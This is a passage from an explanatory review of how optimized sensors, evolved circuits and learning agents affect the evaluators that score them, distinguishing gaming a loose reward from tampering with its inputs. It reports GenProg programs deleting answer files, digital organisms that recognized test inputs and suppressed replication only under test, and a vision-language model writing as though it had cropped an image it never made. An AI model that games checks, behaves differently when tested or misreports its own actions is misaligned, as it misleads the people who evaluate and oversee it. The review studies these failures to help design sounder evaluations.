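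Powers and colleagues then trained controllers for every layout with four different search algorithms, five times each. Layouts with a larger share of successful controllers needed fewer attempts under all four. This is expected for random search, which takes about 550 guesses on average to find a one-in-550 controller and about eight to find a one-in-eight controller. The result is more interesting for the other three algorithms, which use earlier attempts to choose the next one.

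Over 30 runs, searching over the layout and the weights together was significantly faster than searching over the weights alone, even though it involved six numbers instead of two. With the standard layout, the same algorithm never found weights that worked from all four starting points within its budget.

To see why some layouts helped, Powers and colleagues compared the sensor readings from the four starting points by measuring how much stretching and shifting was needed to align the signals. The signals became more alike as the search progressed. They argue that a good layout lets the robot move so that different situations soon look the same, and one response then works for all of them. But when both sensors sat in the same place, the robot failed completely because it had no difference between their readings to guide it.

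The score in this study is the robot's closest distance to the lamp, which the simulator calculates from coordinates, so moving a sensor cannot falsify it. Even with accurate coordinates, the score can still reward the wrong behaviour. One of the 57 "successful" controllers in Powers's earlier sweep drives the robot through the lamp and keeps going. Because the score depends only on the closest approach, this robot scores the same as one that stays by the lamp.

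### A few pixels in place of a camera

*Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras* (Atanov, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses more realistic tasks, including navigation through 3D scans of real buildings. Its basic sensor averages the light from one direction into a single colour reading, like a camera with one pixel. Seven numbers describe the sensor's position, orientation and field of view.

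Some photoreceptor layouts gave the agent no useful information, and it performed about as well as a blind agent, which in the navigation tasks still knew its coordinates and heading. With good layouts, 32 photoreceptors matched a camera of 128 by 128 pixels when both fed the same small network. A camera with a larger, more standard network did better than both.

Training a new policy for every layout would have cost too much, so Atanov and colleagues replaced the two nested loops with one. At the start of each episode, the system draws a layout φ from a bell-shaped distribution D. A single control policy, π, receives φ along with the sensor readings and acts for the rest of the episode. PPO then adjusts both D and π to increase the same reward:

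max over D and π of E_{φ∼D} [ J(φ, π) ]

Choosing the layout is thus the first action of the episode. But the control policy only learns to handle layouts close to the current centre of D, so the search moves in small steps and can get stuck. In a simulated walking task with two photoreceptors, two starting layouts led to final scores of 375 and 562 out of 1,000. Across all experiments, the search improved on its random starting layout 82.5% of the time.

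Atanov and colleagues also asked people to design layouts by intuition, and collected eight for finding a target in a building and six for the walking robot. The human designs varied widely in quality, though the best worked well. The computer's layout was among the best in every setting. With so few human designs, the comparison is better evidence that intuition is unreliable than that the algorithm beats a good engineer.

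With the navigation simulator's default camera, an agent that already knew the target's coordinates scored 0.447 for reaching it by an efficient route, barely more than a blind agent's 0.445. Optimizing the camera's position raised the score to 0.518. On the harder task of finding a green sphere at an unknown location, it raised the success rate from 36% to 41%, compared with 12% for the blind agent.

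The simulators score these tasks from their own records of what the agent did, so a misleading photoreceptor doesn't raise the score. Atanov and colleagues also put 64 photoreceptors on a real robot, which found a ball in an unfamiliar room without any real-world training. The result is encouraging, though the design search ran only in simulation.

### When the lens decides which objects count

Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, designed a camera for a self-driving car together with the software that controls its exposure. A genetic algorithm tried 350 designs, choosing the camera's position on the car, its focal length and an image sensor from a catalogue of 43 commercial models. Meanwhile, one neural network learned to set the exposure time and gain for each frame, and another learned to detect vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs.

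Networks of this kind usually learn by calculating how a small change in each setting would change the error, but the simulator's motion blur prevents this. Yan and colleagues therefore had a second genetic algorithm try small changes to the exposure settings, and trained the exposure network partly to imitate whichever change gave the best detections.

In ordinary conditions, the joint design scored 0.325 for detection accuracy, barely above the 0.318 of the best alternative. With four times the motion blur, the gap widened, with scores of 0.303 and 0.271. The detector had to adapt along with the camera. When Yan and colleagues trained it in advance on images from 350 random cameras and then froze it, accuracy fell from 0.325 to 0.233.

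The accuracy measure, mean average precision, compares the detector's output with the true labels of the objects in the image. Unlike positions read from the simulator, these labels depend on the camera, which determines which objects are in the image. Suppose 20 cars are spread across the half-circle in front of the vehicle. A wide lens shows all 20, and the detector finds 12. A narrow lens shows only the four straight ahead, and the detector finds all of them. The narrow lens scores 100% and the wide one 60%, because only cars in the image count, even though the narrow lens misses 16 of the 20.

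Yan and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that narrow fields of view "may inflate mAP". They added a second term to the fitness score and gave it slightly more weight than the first. This term is the share of all visible objects within 180° that the detector finds. In the example, that share is 60% for the wide lens and 20% for the narrow one. In a separate test on recorded street images, where the field of view could not change, they scored designs on accuracy alone.

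Their results show why the second term is needed. With ten times the normal noise, the optimized camera scored higher on accuracy than an off-the-shelf one (0.296 to 0.263) but found a marginally smaller share of all objects (0.377 to 0.382). Its lens and sensor dimensions imply a field of view of about 73°, against 81° for the off-the-shelf camera. The differences are small, but judged on accuracy alone, the optimized camera would have seemed clearly better.

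The simulator had every car's true position and nobody falsified a label, but the sensor still influenced the score by determining which of those positions the evaluator used. Preventing this requires the simulator to supply both the correct labels and the list of items to score, and to use the same list for every sensor design.

### Designing an instrument for its next measurement

Keshvari and colleagues, whose simulated radar showed the danger of choosing a sensor before its policy, optimize three things together: the geometry c of an instrument, the policy π that picks each measurement, and the inference that turns readings into a conclusion. Their objective is

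V(c, π) = E_x E_{y | x, π, c} [ Φ(x, s₁…s_K, c) ]

Here x is the unknown quantity, s₁ to s_K are the K measurements the policy chooses, y stands for the readings and Φ is the reward. After each reading, Bayes' rule updates a probability distribution over x, called the belief, and the policy uses the belief to choose the next measurement. For small problems, Keshvari and colleagues compute the best policy exactly by working backwards from the last measurement.

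Φ can take three forms, and the evaluator needs different data for each. The first is the negative squared error of the final estimate, which requires the true x. The second is the reduction in the belief's uncertainty, which doesn't require it. The third is Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the readings respond to small changes in x.

The uncertainty reward depends on how concentrated the belief is, so a belief concentrated on the wrong answer scores as high as one equally concentrated on the right answer. In the radar example, the best adaptive design produced a belief concentrated on the right answer in 85% of cases and on a wrong answer in nearly 12%. On average this does no harm in the simulation, because the readings come from the same sensor model that the inference uses, so confidence matches accuracy over many trials. If a manufactured instrument behaved differently from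 its model, the belief could be concentrated on wrong answers much more often without lowering the reward. The squared-error reward would fall, but computing it outside a simulator requires finding out the true x.

Optimizing a sensor for a score based on sensitivity can lead to much larger errors. Keshvari and colleagues simulated a magnetic field sensor and compared their adaptive design with one that maximized an information bound for a fixed series of measurements. The two searches ended in opposite corners of the range of allowed hardware, and the fixed-series design's mean squared error was 202 times larger. That design always used long measurements, which are very precise but ambiguous, like a clock with only a minute hand. The adaptive design took a short, coarse measurement first to resolve the ambiguity.

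In a third example, optimizing an optical chip with 90,000 adjustable pixels cut the relative error from 120% to 0.97%. The 120% is the error of a randomized design, which is a weak baseline. The optimized chip's error was already 3.4% after one measurement.

Keshvari and colleagues left neural-network policies out of their method because a flexible network can learn to compensate for poor hardware, so improving the hardware brings little benefit. The eye, photoreceptor and car-camera studies all train neural networks, so they could have the same problem. But their sensors changed a lot during the search, which suggests that the problem was not severe.

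### What a task-specific sensor leaves out

The eye simulation is good evidence that the task shapes the sensor, since both populations started from the same primitive eye and evolved under the same algorithm. Braccini notes that in Balakrishnan and Honavar's 1996 experiments, evolution produced robots with fewer sensors than the designers had made available, although extra sensors carried no penalty. However, some of the sparseness in evolved sensing comes from the rules of the simulation. In MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*, Tiwary explains that constraints such as a limited number of pixels "drive the design process".

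These studies provide almost no evidence about whether an optimizer would distort its evaluator's data if it could, because in most of them it couldn't. One exception was the car camera, whose designers had to block a way for the optimizer to do this.

A sensor can also fit its task so closely that it records nothing else. The sorting robot's sensor B identifies 95% of stones correctly. A sensor D could do the same and also detect whether a person's hand is in the bin, which would make it more informative in Blackwell's sense. If the score counts only stones, both sensors earn 0.45 per stone, so the search does not favour D. If the score includes costs and D costs a penny more, the search selects B.

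This differs from tampering because the score correctly measures what it is meant to measure. It becomes a problem when somebody wants the robot to do something else. Engineers can retrain a policy that ignores hands, but only if the sensor records hands. Keshvari and colleagues describe information that the hardware fails to capture as "irrevocably lost to any downstream algorithm".

Atanov and colleagues tested how well their layouts transfer between tasks, using two pairs of closely related tasks, such as standing and walking with the same simulated body. Layouts that were good for one task were usually good for the other, but some did well on one and poorly on its partner. Atanov and colleagues conclude that a search for a reusable sensor has to optimize for more than performance on one task. The light-sensor study suggests one reason a layout may not transfer. Its best layouts worked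 by making different situations look alike, which helps only if the differences don't matter to the task.

Yan and colleagues' solution was to add the missing objects to the score, which works only for omissions the designer has thought of. Keshvari and colleagues' uncertainty reward has the same limit, even though it rewards information, because it covers only the unknown x that the designer specifies. If x lists the types of the stones but leaves out the hand, the reward gives no credit for detecting the hand. If the finished robot's own sensor later supplies the evaluator's records, whoever checks them will not see the hand either.

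## Hardware evolution and the signals of the laboratory

A physical circuit, unlike a simulated world, has no stored record of its true state for an evaluator to read. An experimenter has to measure the circuit with an instrument that shares its bench, power supply and surrounding air.

Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, calls hardware evolution "intrinsic" when each candidate is scored by measuring it on a real chip. His evolved circuit could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, but *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes some odd dependencies. The circuit had an operating range of only plus or minus 5°C. It failed on another chip, and even on another part of the same chip, until Thompson evolved it a little further. It also depended on parts of the chip outside its connected path.

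### A radio among the oscillators

Paul Layzell, then at the University of Sussex, built a board for studying such effects. Its roughly 1,500 electronic switches, which a computer can set in under a millisecond, connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe an experiment in which Layzell plugged in ten transistors and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The target frequency was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor at a known rate. Layzell supplied no capacitors, because large ones are hard to fit on a chip.

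A random tangle of transistors almost never oscillates, so in preliminary trials that rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was just noise. The score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies recorded, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the average frequency is on target, and the ratio of f_min to f_max penalizes drift, so a signal that varied between 20 and 30 kHz would lose a third of its points for frequency. An output at 60 Hz or below scored only a. Layzell chose that cut-off to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, one stray signal he had anticipated a circuit might pick up.

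Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Nobody fully understands how they work. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and simulated copies of the circuits did not oscillate at all.

Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

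A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, since a faint signal would otherwise drain away. The metal tracks printed on the board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and fell again if the person was earthed.

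The radios scored well because the computer sampled each circuit so briefly. It took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart, which covers 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz. Fluctuations that were obvious on an oscilloscope could be small within that time, and the ratio f_min / f_max then stayed close to 1. The frequency meter accepted any signal above 10 millivolts, so weak signals counted too. The points for amplitude had also favoured amplifiers from the start, regardless of which signal they amplified.

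Bird and Layzell write that it "seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals. The open switch and the effect of the hand make this explanation plausible, but they do not report switching off the computers, which would have been an easy direct test. Later accounts differ from the original paper. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that "cheated", where the paper refers to "some circuits". Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), appeared to say that the researchers had made the aerial themselves, and the journal printed a correction crediting the circuits.

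### Circuits that relied on the room

An earlier experiment of Layzell's produced a circuit that could not work without the oscilloscope. The task was to evolve a NOT gate, which outputs a high voltage for a low input and a low voltage for a high input. A computer applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order, measured the output through a converter card, and scored each circuit on the difference between its outputs for low and high inputs. The circuits could use two transistors. The search took about 2,000 generations to produce anything better than a constant output, and about 50 more to reach a nearly perfect gate.

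The finished circuit had no connection to the 0 V line, so in theory it should not have worked. Its only path to 0 V ran through the oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to watch the output, which behaves like a 10-million-ohm resistor. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell also report that a simulated version worked once it included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. Layzell had put a large resistor on the input line, partly to stop circuits from drawing their power from the test signal, but he had not considered the effect of the oscilloscope on the output.

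Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. When the computer set the switches again, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off, so it was not using the iron as a source of some signal, although retellings can suggest that it was. Bird and Layzell infer that the brief disturbance in the power supply disrupted the circuit's oscillation. The circuit also failed if the computer set the same switches in a different order, probably because it depended on electric charge left behind by one particular sequence.

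Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolvable systems, told Salon about a problem that more closely resembles the oscilloscope case. Researchers sometimes powered a circuit through a faulty wire by mistake, and repairing the wire often eliminated many of the most promising designs.

### Which of these count as tampering

Some circuits picked up the radio waves with a sensor that nobody had designed, which is not tampering in itself. If the task had been to detect whether a nearby computer was switched on, the same aerial would have been a good solution and deserved its score.

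Layzell's scoring rule was also loose, since it rewarded noise and measured stability over 2 milliseconds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from reward-input tampering, in which the agent pushes the reward function's inputs outside the range the designer intended. An agent can game a loose rule by seeking out situations the designer never meant to reward, but the rule's inputs are still accurate.

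Making the evaluator's instrument part of the solution counts as tampering if it falsifies the reading. The oscilloscope did not falsify the score, which came from the converter card's measurements of voltages that were really there. While the oscilloscope was connected, the circuit did turn high inputs into low outputs. Layzell's mistake was to assume that the system he was scoring included only the board.

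The radios are harder to classify because that depends on what the task was. If the task was to put a steady 25 kHz signal on the output wire, the radios failed, and the scoring rule was too loose to detect it, though longer sampling would have. But Layzell wanted a circuit that generates its own signal, and a 25 kHz reading was supposed to show that it did. In that case, amplifying a computer's signal is like putting a photograph in front of a camera, because the meter works correctly and the evaluator is still misled. If one of the computers had happened to emit a strong, steady 25 kHz wave, no scoring rule based only on the output could have distinguished the radio from an oscillator. The actual radios produced a jittery signal that a stricter rule could have detected, so the loose rule explains most of their success.

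Evolved software shows the difference between gaming and tampering more clearly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results, including several from GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code and counting how many tests they pass. One test suite checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. This was gaming, because the evaluator read the output correctly. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and the others in its population. This was tampering, even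 though it arose from blind mutation, because the candidate altered the records used to compute the score.

### Pask's ear and the case against simulation

Bird and Layzell were more interested in where new senses come from than in cheating. They regard the radio as only the second device to construct its own sensor in roughly the way natural evolution does. The first was an "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask grew in a dish in the 1950s.

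Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. Iron conducts better than the solution, so more current then flowed along the threads. Unused threads dissolved. To train the dish, Pask rewarded the responses he wanted with more current, which allowed more growth but did not specify what should grow.

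*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) retells a night in 1956 or 1957 when Pask and his colleague Stafford Beer tried to make the dish respond to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask, watching the dish, announced that it was "growing an ear". Beer told the story more than 40 years later and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Pask's own 1959 account describes further experiments in which a network of threads learned to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. The training took about half a day. He also grew networks that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

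Pask rewarded his dish for responding to sound, so he wanted it to become sensitive to sound. The task for Layzell's circuits did not require them to sense anything. Both devices show the same physical flexibility, but only the radio scored by using a sense that the experimenter did not want.

From these two cases, Bird and Layzell argue that simulating the evolution of a truly new sensor is practically impossible. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor, and has to leave out everything that seems irrelevant, or the simulation would take too long to run. The search can then choose only among interactions the programmer has listed. A physical system escapes this limit if its parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus.

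Layzell's own simulations support the argument. The simulated NOT gate worked only because somebody knew about the oscilloscope and added a resistor to represent it. The simulated oscillators failed even though they included all the stray capacitance he expected to find in the real circuits, so the simulation was missing something else that mattered. A simulated circuit can pick up radio waves from a nearby computer only if a programmer has included them in the simulation.

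But a programmer can write an interaction into a simulation without realizing it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved simulated agents that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best agents ignored most of their sensory input. The program always alternated food and poison, so an agent could choose correctly by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. The researchers had not intended this pattern, and they removed it by shuffling the objects.

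Bird and Layzell would probably not call this a new sensor, because the agents used only signals that the program already supplied. Bird and colleagues explain the distinction with an alphabet analogy, in which a simulated agent can form new words from a fixed set of letters, while Pask's dish could add letters. They are also more cautious than the previous year's paper, and say it is undecided whether a purely computational process could add letters too. The distinction is reasonable for studying the origin of senses, but it gives little reassurance to someone designing a test, because an agent that uses existing signals in an unexpected way can mislead an experimenter as easily as one that creates a new sensor.

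### Digital organisms that recognized a test

The clearest example in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes from Charles Ofria, who studied small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so reproduced faster. Ofria wanted to study how populations become robust to harmful mutations without the programs also getting better at reproducing. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system therefore paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

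Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared harmless in the test and reproduced quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only part of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then benefit from the task in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during the experiment, instead of relying on a separate test, and eliminating any organism that would have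 out-replicated its ancestors.

The two ways of passing the test differ in the same way as GenProg's two tricks. Ofria assumed that an organism's rate in the test would match its rate outside. This was false for organisms that recognized the test inputs, so the filter received misleading information about them, although they had not altered the measuring code. This fits the definition of reward-input tampering reasonably well if the filter is treated as the reward function. An organism that acts at random behaves the same way inside and outside the test and passes by luck. It benefits from a test that is too short, much as the radios benefited from a 2-millisecond sample.

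We can't tell from these cases how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on research mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of the best. They believe that scoring rules that reward the wrong thing are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but they leave a proper survey to future work. Choosing the best stories makes such cases look more dramatic than they usually are. Many other cases probably go unpublished, because researchers tend to fix the problem and report only the final experiment.

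The experimenters also found these cases by inspecting results that looked wrong, such as a jittery trace on a screen or a replication rate that should have stayed flat. They might have counted a radio as an oscillator if its signal had been steadier. Even for Layzell's 20 runs, where a count would have been possible, Bird and Layzell report the number of successful oscillators but not the number of radios.

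## Learning where to look and what to attend to

Evolution can shape an eye, but an agent with a movable eye must still choose where to point it at every moment. To learn this, it needs a signal that separates good views from bad ones. The task reward is a weak signal for this. If the bench robot loses a point for dropping a rock into the bin, the arm may have picked the wrong stone or the camera may have been facing the wall.

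### One policy for the arm and one for the camera

Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, present a method, SUGARL, that gives the camera its own policy and its own reward. The agent takes two actions at every step. The motor action changes the world, and the sensory action changes only the agent's view of it. Six motor actions and 16 camera positions would make 96 combinations, and an agent that learned a value for each one would need a lot of experience. SUGARL's network instead has one image encoder and two outputs, which estimate the future reward from each motor action and each view. The estimates add up:

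Q = Q_motor + Q_sensory

The agent picks the best motor action and the best view separately, but the algorithm trains both outputs on the same reward.

Part of that reward comes from another network, which receives two consecutive views and guesses the motor action that the agent took between them. If the agent's own movement is hard to recognize from the views, the camera was probably pointing somewhere unhelpful. The reward at each step is

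r = r_task − β(1 − p)

p is the probability that the guessing network assigns to the action the agent took. The penalty ranges from zero for a perfect guess to β for a completely wrong one. Shang and Ryoo set β to roughly the average task reward per step, so that neither term dominates. They use a penalty because a bonus for good views would let the agent earn reward just by watching itself move. With a penalty, the total reward can never exceed the task reward.

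Shang and Ryoo tested SUGARL on 26 Atari games. The agent saw only a square window of the screen, in one of 16 positions, and a short memory stitched recent windows together. Scores are scaled so that 1 matches an ordinary agent that saw the whole screen for the same million steps. With a window covering about a third of the screen, SUGARL scored 0.81. Without the penalty for bad views it scored 0.42, and a window that moved at random scored 0.37. When Shang and Ryoo added a blurred image of the rest of the screen, SUGARL slightly outscored the full-screen agent overall and beat it in 13 of the 26 games. Selective looking can evidently speed up early learning. But after five million steps the full-screen agent had reached 4.1, and SUGARL was learning more slowly.

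In five simulated robot tasks, the sensory policy moved a camera through three-dimensional space. Shang and Ryoo compared it with four camera positions chosen by hand.

| Task | SUGARL, best of three memory designs | Camera trained on the view reward alone | One policy for arm and camera | Best hand-chosen camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | 74.1 | 43.6 | 12.4 | 49.4 |
| Opening a door | 291.0 | 175.4 | 22.8 | 240.6 |
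| Fitting a nut | 108.6 | 58.0 | 8.4 | 102.9 |
| Lifting a block | 88.8 | 107.2 | 10.7 | 233.9 |
| Stacking blocks | 32.4 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 73.0 |

SUGARL did best on the three harder tasks, though only narrowly on the nut task. On the two easier ones, a camera mounted on the gripper scored more than twice as high as SUGARL, so an engineer who already knows a good view should probably use it.

### Easy views that reveal nothing useful

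The penalty depends on whether the views reveal the robot's movement, which they can do without showing any stones. A camera that films the robot's elbow could avoid the penalty completely. If the robot always made the same movement, any camera could do so, because the guessing network would not need an image. The two policies could also develop a code, since both read the same observation. For example, the camera could shift left whenever the arm moves left, which would reveal the motor action even with the arm out of view.

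Shang and Ryoo report none of these tricks. The task reward discourages them, since a robot that watches its elbow will sort few stones and earn little reward. Their heat maps also show the window in sensible places. In the tank game *Battlezone*, for example, it stayed on the gunsight and the area where enemies appear. However, they found that a sensory policy "usually fails to learn" from the view reward alone, and this version scored lower on four of the five tasks. They also note as a limitation that the view reward focuses on the agent's own movements, and suggest adding predictions about other objects.

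The simulator computes the task reward from the true state, which by definition a sensory action cannot change. The other part of the reward, the view penalty, depends on the images, so a sensory policy can reduce it without helping the arm. At best this penalty is zero, so the possible gain is small.

### Glimpses and patches

In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from a few glimpses instead of processing the whole image in detail. Each glimpse is a small patch of the image, sometimes with coarser patches of its surroundings, much as human vision is sharpest at the centre. The network combines each glimpse with its memory of earlier ones, chooses where to look next, and names the digit after the last glimpse.

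Ordinary training cannot adjust the locations, because jumping to a new spot is not a smooth change whose effect on the error the program can calculate. Mnih and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule. The program picks each location at random near the network's proposal and gives a reward, R, of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then changes the network's parameters, θ, in proportion to

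(R − b) · ∇_θ log π(location)

where b is the reward the network expected. A correct answer that the network did not expect makes the chosen locations more likely next time. Nobody has to specify where a good reader of digits would look.

The network misclassified 42.85% of the digits with one glimpse at a random spot and 1.29% with six learned glimpses, about the same as the 1.35% error of a network given the whole image. A seventh glimpse raised the error to 1.47%, so adding glimpses did not always help. When the digits could appear anywhere in a larger image, the error was 1.84% with eight glimpses, against 2.31% for a standard convolutional network given the whole image. Mnih and colleagues report a larger advantage on images with added clutter. The network had trained on shifted digits, so these results don't show how it would handle a kind of change that was absent from its training.

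The patch selector that Tang and colleagues evolved works on moving scenes. It compares every patch of the image with every other, using

A = softmax( (XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √d )

X holds the patches, one per row, d is the number of values in each patch, and W_k and W_q are two small tables of learned numbers. The softmax makes each row of A sum to 1, so each patch in effect distributes one vote among all the patches. The program adds up the votes, keeps the patches with the most, and passes features of only those patches to a small controller. This hard cut-off also blocks ordinary gradient training, but evolution can still train the agent because it uses only the final score. The whole agent has fewer than 4,000 adjustable numbers. It averaged 914 points in a car-racing game, where 900 counts as solved, and 1,125 in a game of dodging fireballs, where 750 does.

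In the racing game, the selected patches lay mostly along the edges of the road. Tang and colleagues report that their agents kept working after changes to irrelevant parts of the scene, while conventional agents failed. A plausible explanation is that a change in a discarded patch cannot reach the controller unless it alters the vote. The same filter would be dangerous if something important appeared in a patch that had never mattered before. Tang and colleagues took their inspiration from inattentional blindness, the human tendency to miss things in plain sight.

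The evaluator does not use the filtered input in either system. A stored label determines whether the digit is right, and the game computes its own score, so the filter can affect the score only by changing what the agent does. If the bench robot's filter removed every patch containing a rock, the robot would lose the information it needs to avoid rocks, and its true count would suffer. But if a reward model received the same filtered patches, the missing rocks would raise the score, just as they do when the robot pans its only camera away from them.

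### Robots that learn gaze from demonstrations

In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) trained a mechanical eyeball beside a robot arm to choose where to look. They recorded people steering the arm while a 360° camera filmed the scene, which let them compute what the eye would have seen in any direction. They trained a "hand" policy to copy the human movements from the eye's view and used its accuracy as the reward for an "eye" policy, an approach that Hari and colleagues later reused. The eye policy learned to search for an object, and to switch to the next one after a grasp, without any examples of human gaze.

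The eyeball helped most when the scene changed during the task. In one test, the arm had to pick up an eraser and put it on a shelf. It succeeded every time with a wrist camera and in 60% of trials with the eyeball. When the experimenters moved the shelf after the grasp, the arm placed the eraser every time with the eyeball and in 10% of trials with the wrist camera.

The training also produced a shortcut that Kerr and colleagues call "blind grasping". The robot sometimes looked left, saw no towel, and reached for an average position on the right. They trace this to the recordings, which had few examples near the edges of the workspace. Even with the recordings intact, the robot could therefore predict the recorded movement fairly well and earn much of the reward after a quick look to the left, but that look was not enough to pick up a real towel.

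In the successor system, Hari and colleagues tried to prevent one kind of shortcut by scoring only the arm that moved more in the demonstration, since the other arm's position might correlate with the right answer by accident. They also scattered colourful distractors on the table in three tasks. The robot with learned gaze made the correct first grasp in 56 of 75 trials, compared with 35 for a robot with wrist cameras and 12 for one with a fixed view. However, it finished the whole task in only 17 of 75 trials (23%), compared with 8 for the robot with wrist cameras and 0 for the one with a fixed view. On an uncluttered table, the robot with learned gaze had finished between 76% and 94% of trials on the same tasks.

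### Training models to crop and zoom

Vision-language models can also choose what to look at by requesting an enlarged crop of any region of an image, instead of answering from one pass over it. Reinforcement learning can train this behavior by sampling several attempts at each question and strengthening those that receive more reward than the group's average.

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models this way on about 15,000 questions. They then tested 21 saved versions of each model with and without the cropping tool, which let them split the improvement into two parts:

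change with tool = change without tool + change in the tool's advantage

The second part made up only 30% of the total change for one model and 22% for the other, so most of what the models learned also worked when they could not zoom. In a further test that supports this reading, Ma and colleagues trained the weaker model without the tool from the start. It answered 64.4% of questions correctly without zooming, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool.

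The models learned to avoid some of the harm the tool had caused, such as spoiling an answer they would otherwise have got right, but they learned much less about using it on hard questions. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that the weaker model still got wrong after training, with or without the tool. The model had not zoomed in on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of these and judged that it clearly should have zoomed in on 82. It did zoom in on the other 99 questions, but it chose the wrong region in 52 and misread a suitable crop in 37. In the remaining ten, the detail was hard to see even in the right crop.

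A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model looked in the right place. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked this on questions about small objects in large photographs. For two models trained to crop, they had GPT-4o judge whether any of the crops behind each correct answer contained the object in question. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. A third model, Thyme, called its visual tools in fewer than 10% of attempts and often wrote as though it had a cropped image when it had not made one. Hou and colleagues suggest that models can often guess the answer from the wording of the options.

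Some developers add a bonus for using the tool, which a model can earn even when the tool doesn't help. Hou and colleagues attribute unnecessary image operations and trivial computations to such bonuses. Ma and colleagues found that a simple bonus mainly changed how often their models zoomed in and produced no lasting improvement on hard questions.

Hou and colleagues instead reward useful crops. During training, a second vision-language model receives the question and the crop, but not the first model's reasoning, and judges whether the crop provides useful evidence. A crop of nearly the whole picture usually gets little reward because the object is too small in it. Correct answers still count for more than good crops, and questions that need no visual search earn no bonus for cropping. The resulting model found the object in its crops 1.3 to 2 times as often as other models trained to crop.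 It correctly answered 84.8% of questions in one visual-search test, compared with 75.0% for the model it started from. In a comparison of reward designs, the crop reward raised average scores by two to three points over a reward for answers alone, a much smaller gain than the improvement in finding the object.

This solution also changes what the evaluator reads. The reward for the final answer depends on a stored label that cropping cannot affect, but the crop reward depends on an image the trained model produced. The model works in a restricted environment and cannot alter the original photograph. If its code could paint the missing object into the crop, the judge would be scoring a faked image, as if someone had taped a photograph over a camera's lens. Using GPT-4o for the later check was sensible because training had not optimized the crops to score well with that judge.

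### The noisy TV

An intrinsic reward is one that an agent computes from its own observations or internal state, without any outside measurement of success. It can keep the agent exploring when the task rarely gives points. In a common version, the agent predicts its next observation, and its reward is the size of its error. Unfamiliar places produce large errors, so the agent seeks them out, learns to predict them and moves on. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) reports that this reward alone was enough for agents to learn many Atari games.

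The method fails when something stays unpredictable forever. Burda and colleagues put a TV that showed random images in a simulated maze, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next image, so it kept earning reward for watching. The TV drastically slowed agents' progress towards the maze's goal, although some eventually learned to reach it consistently.

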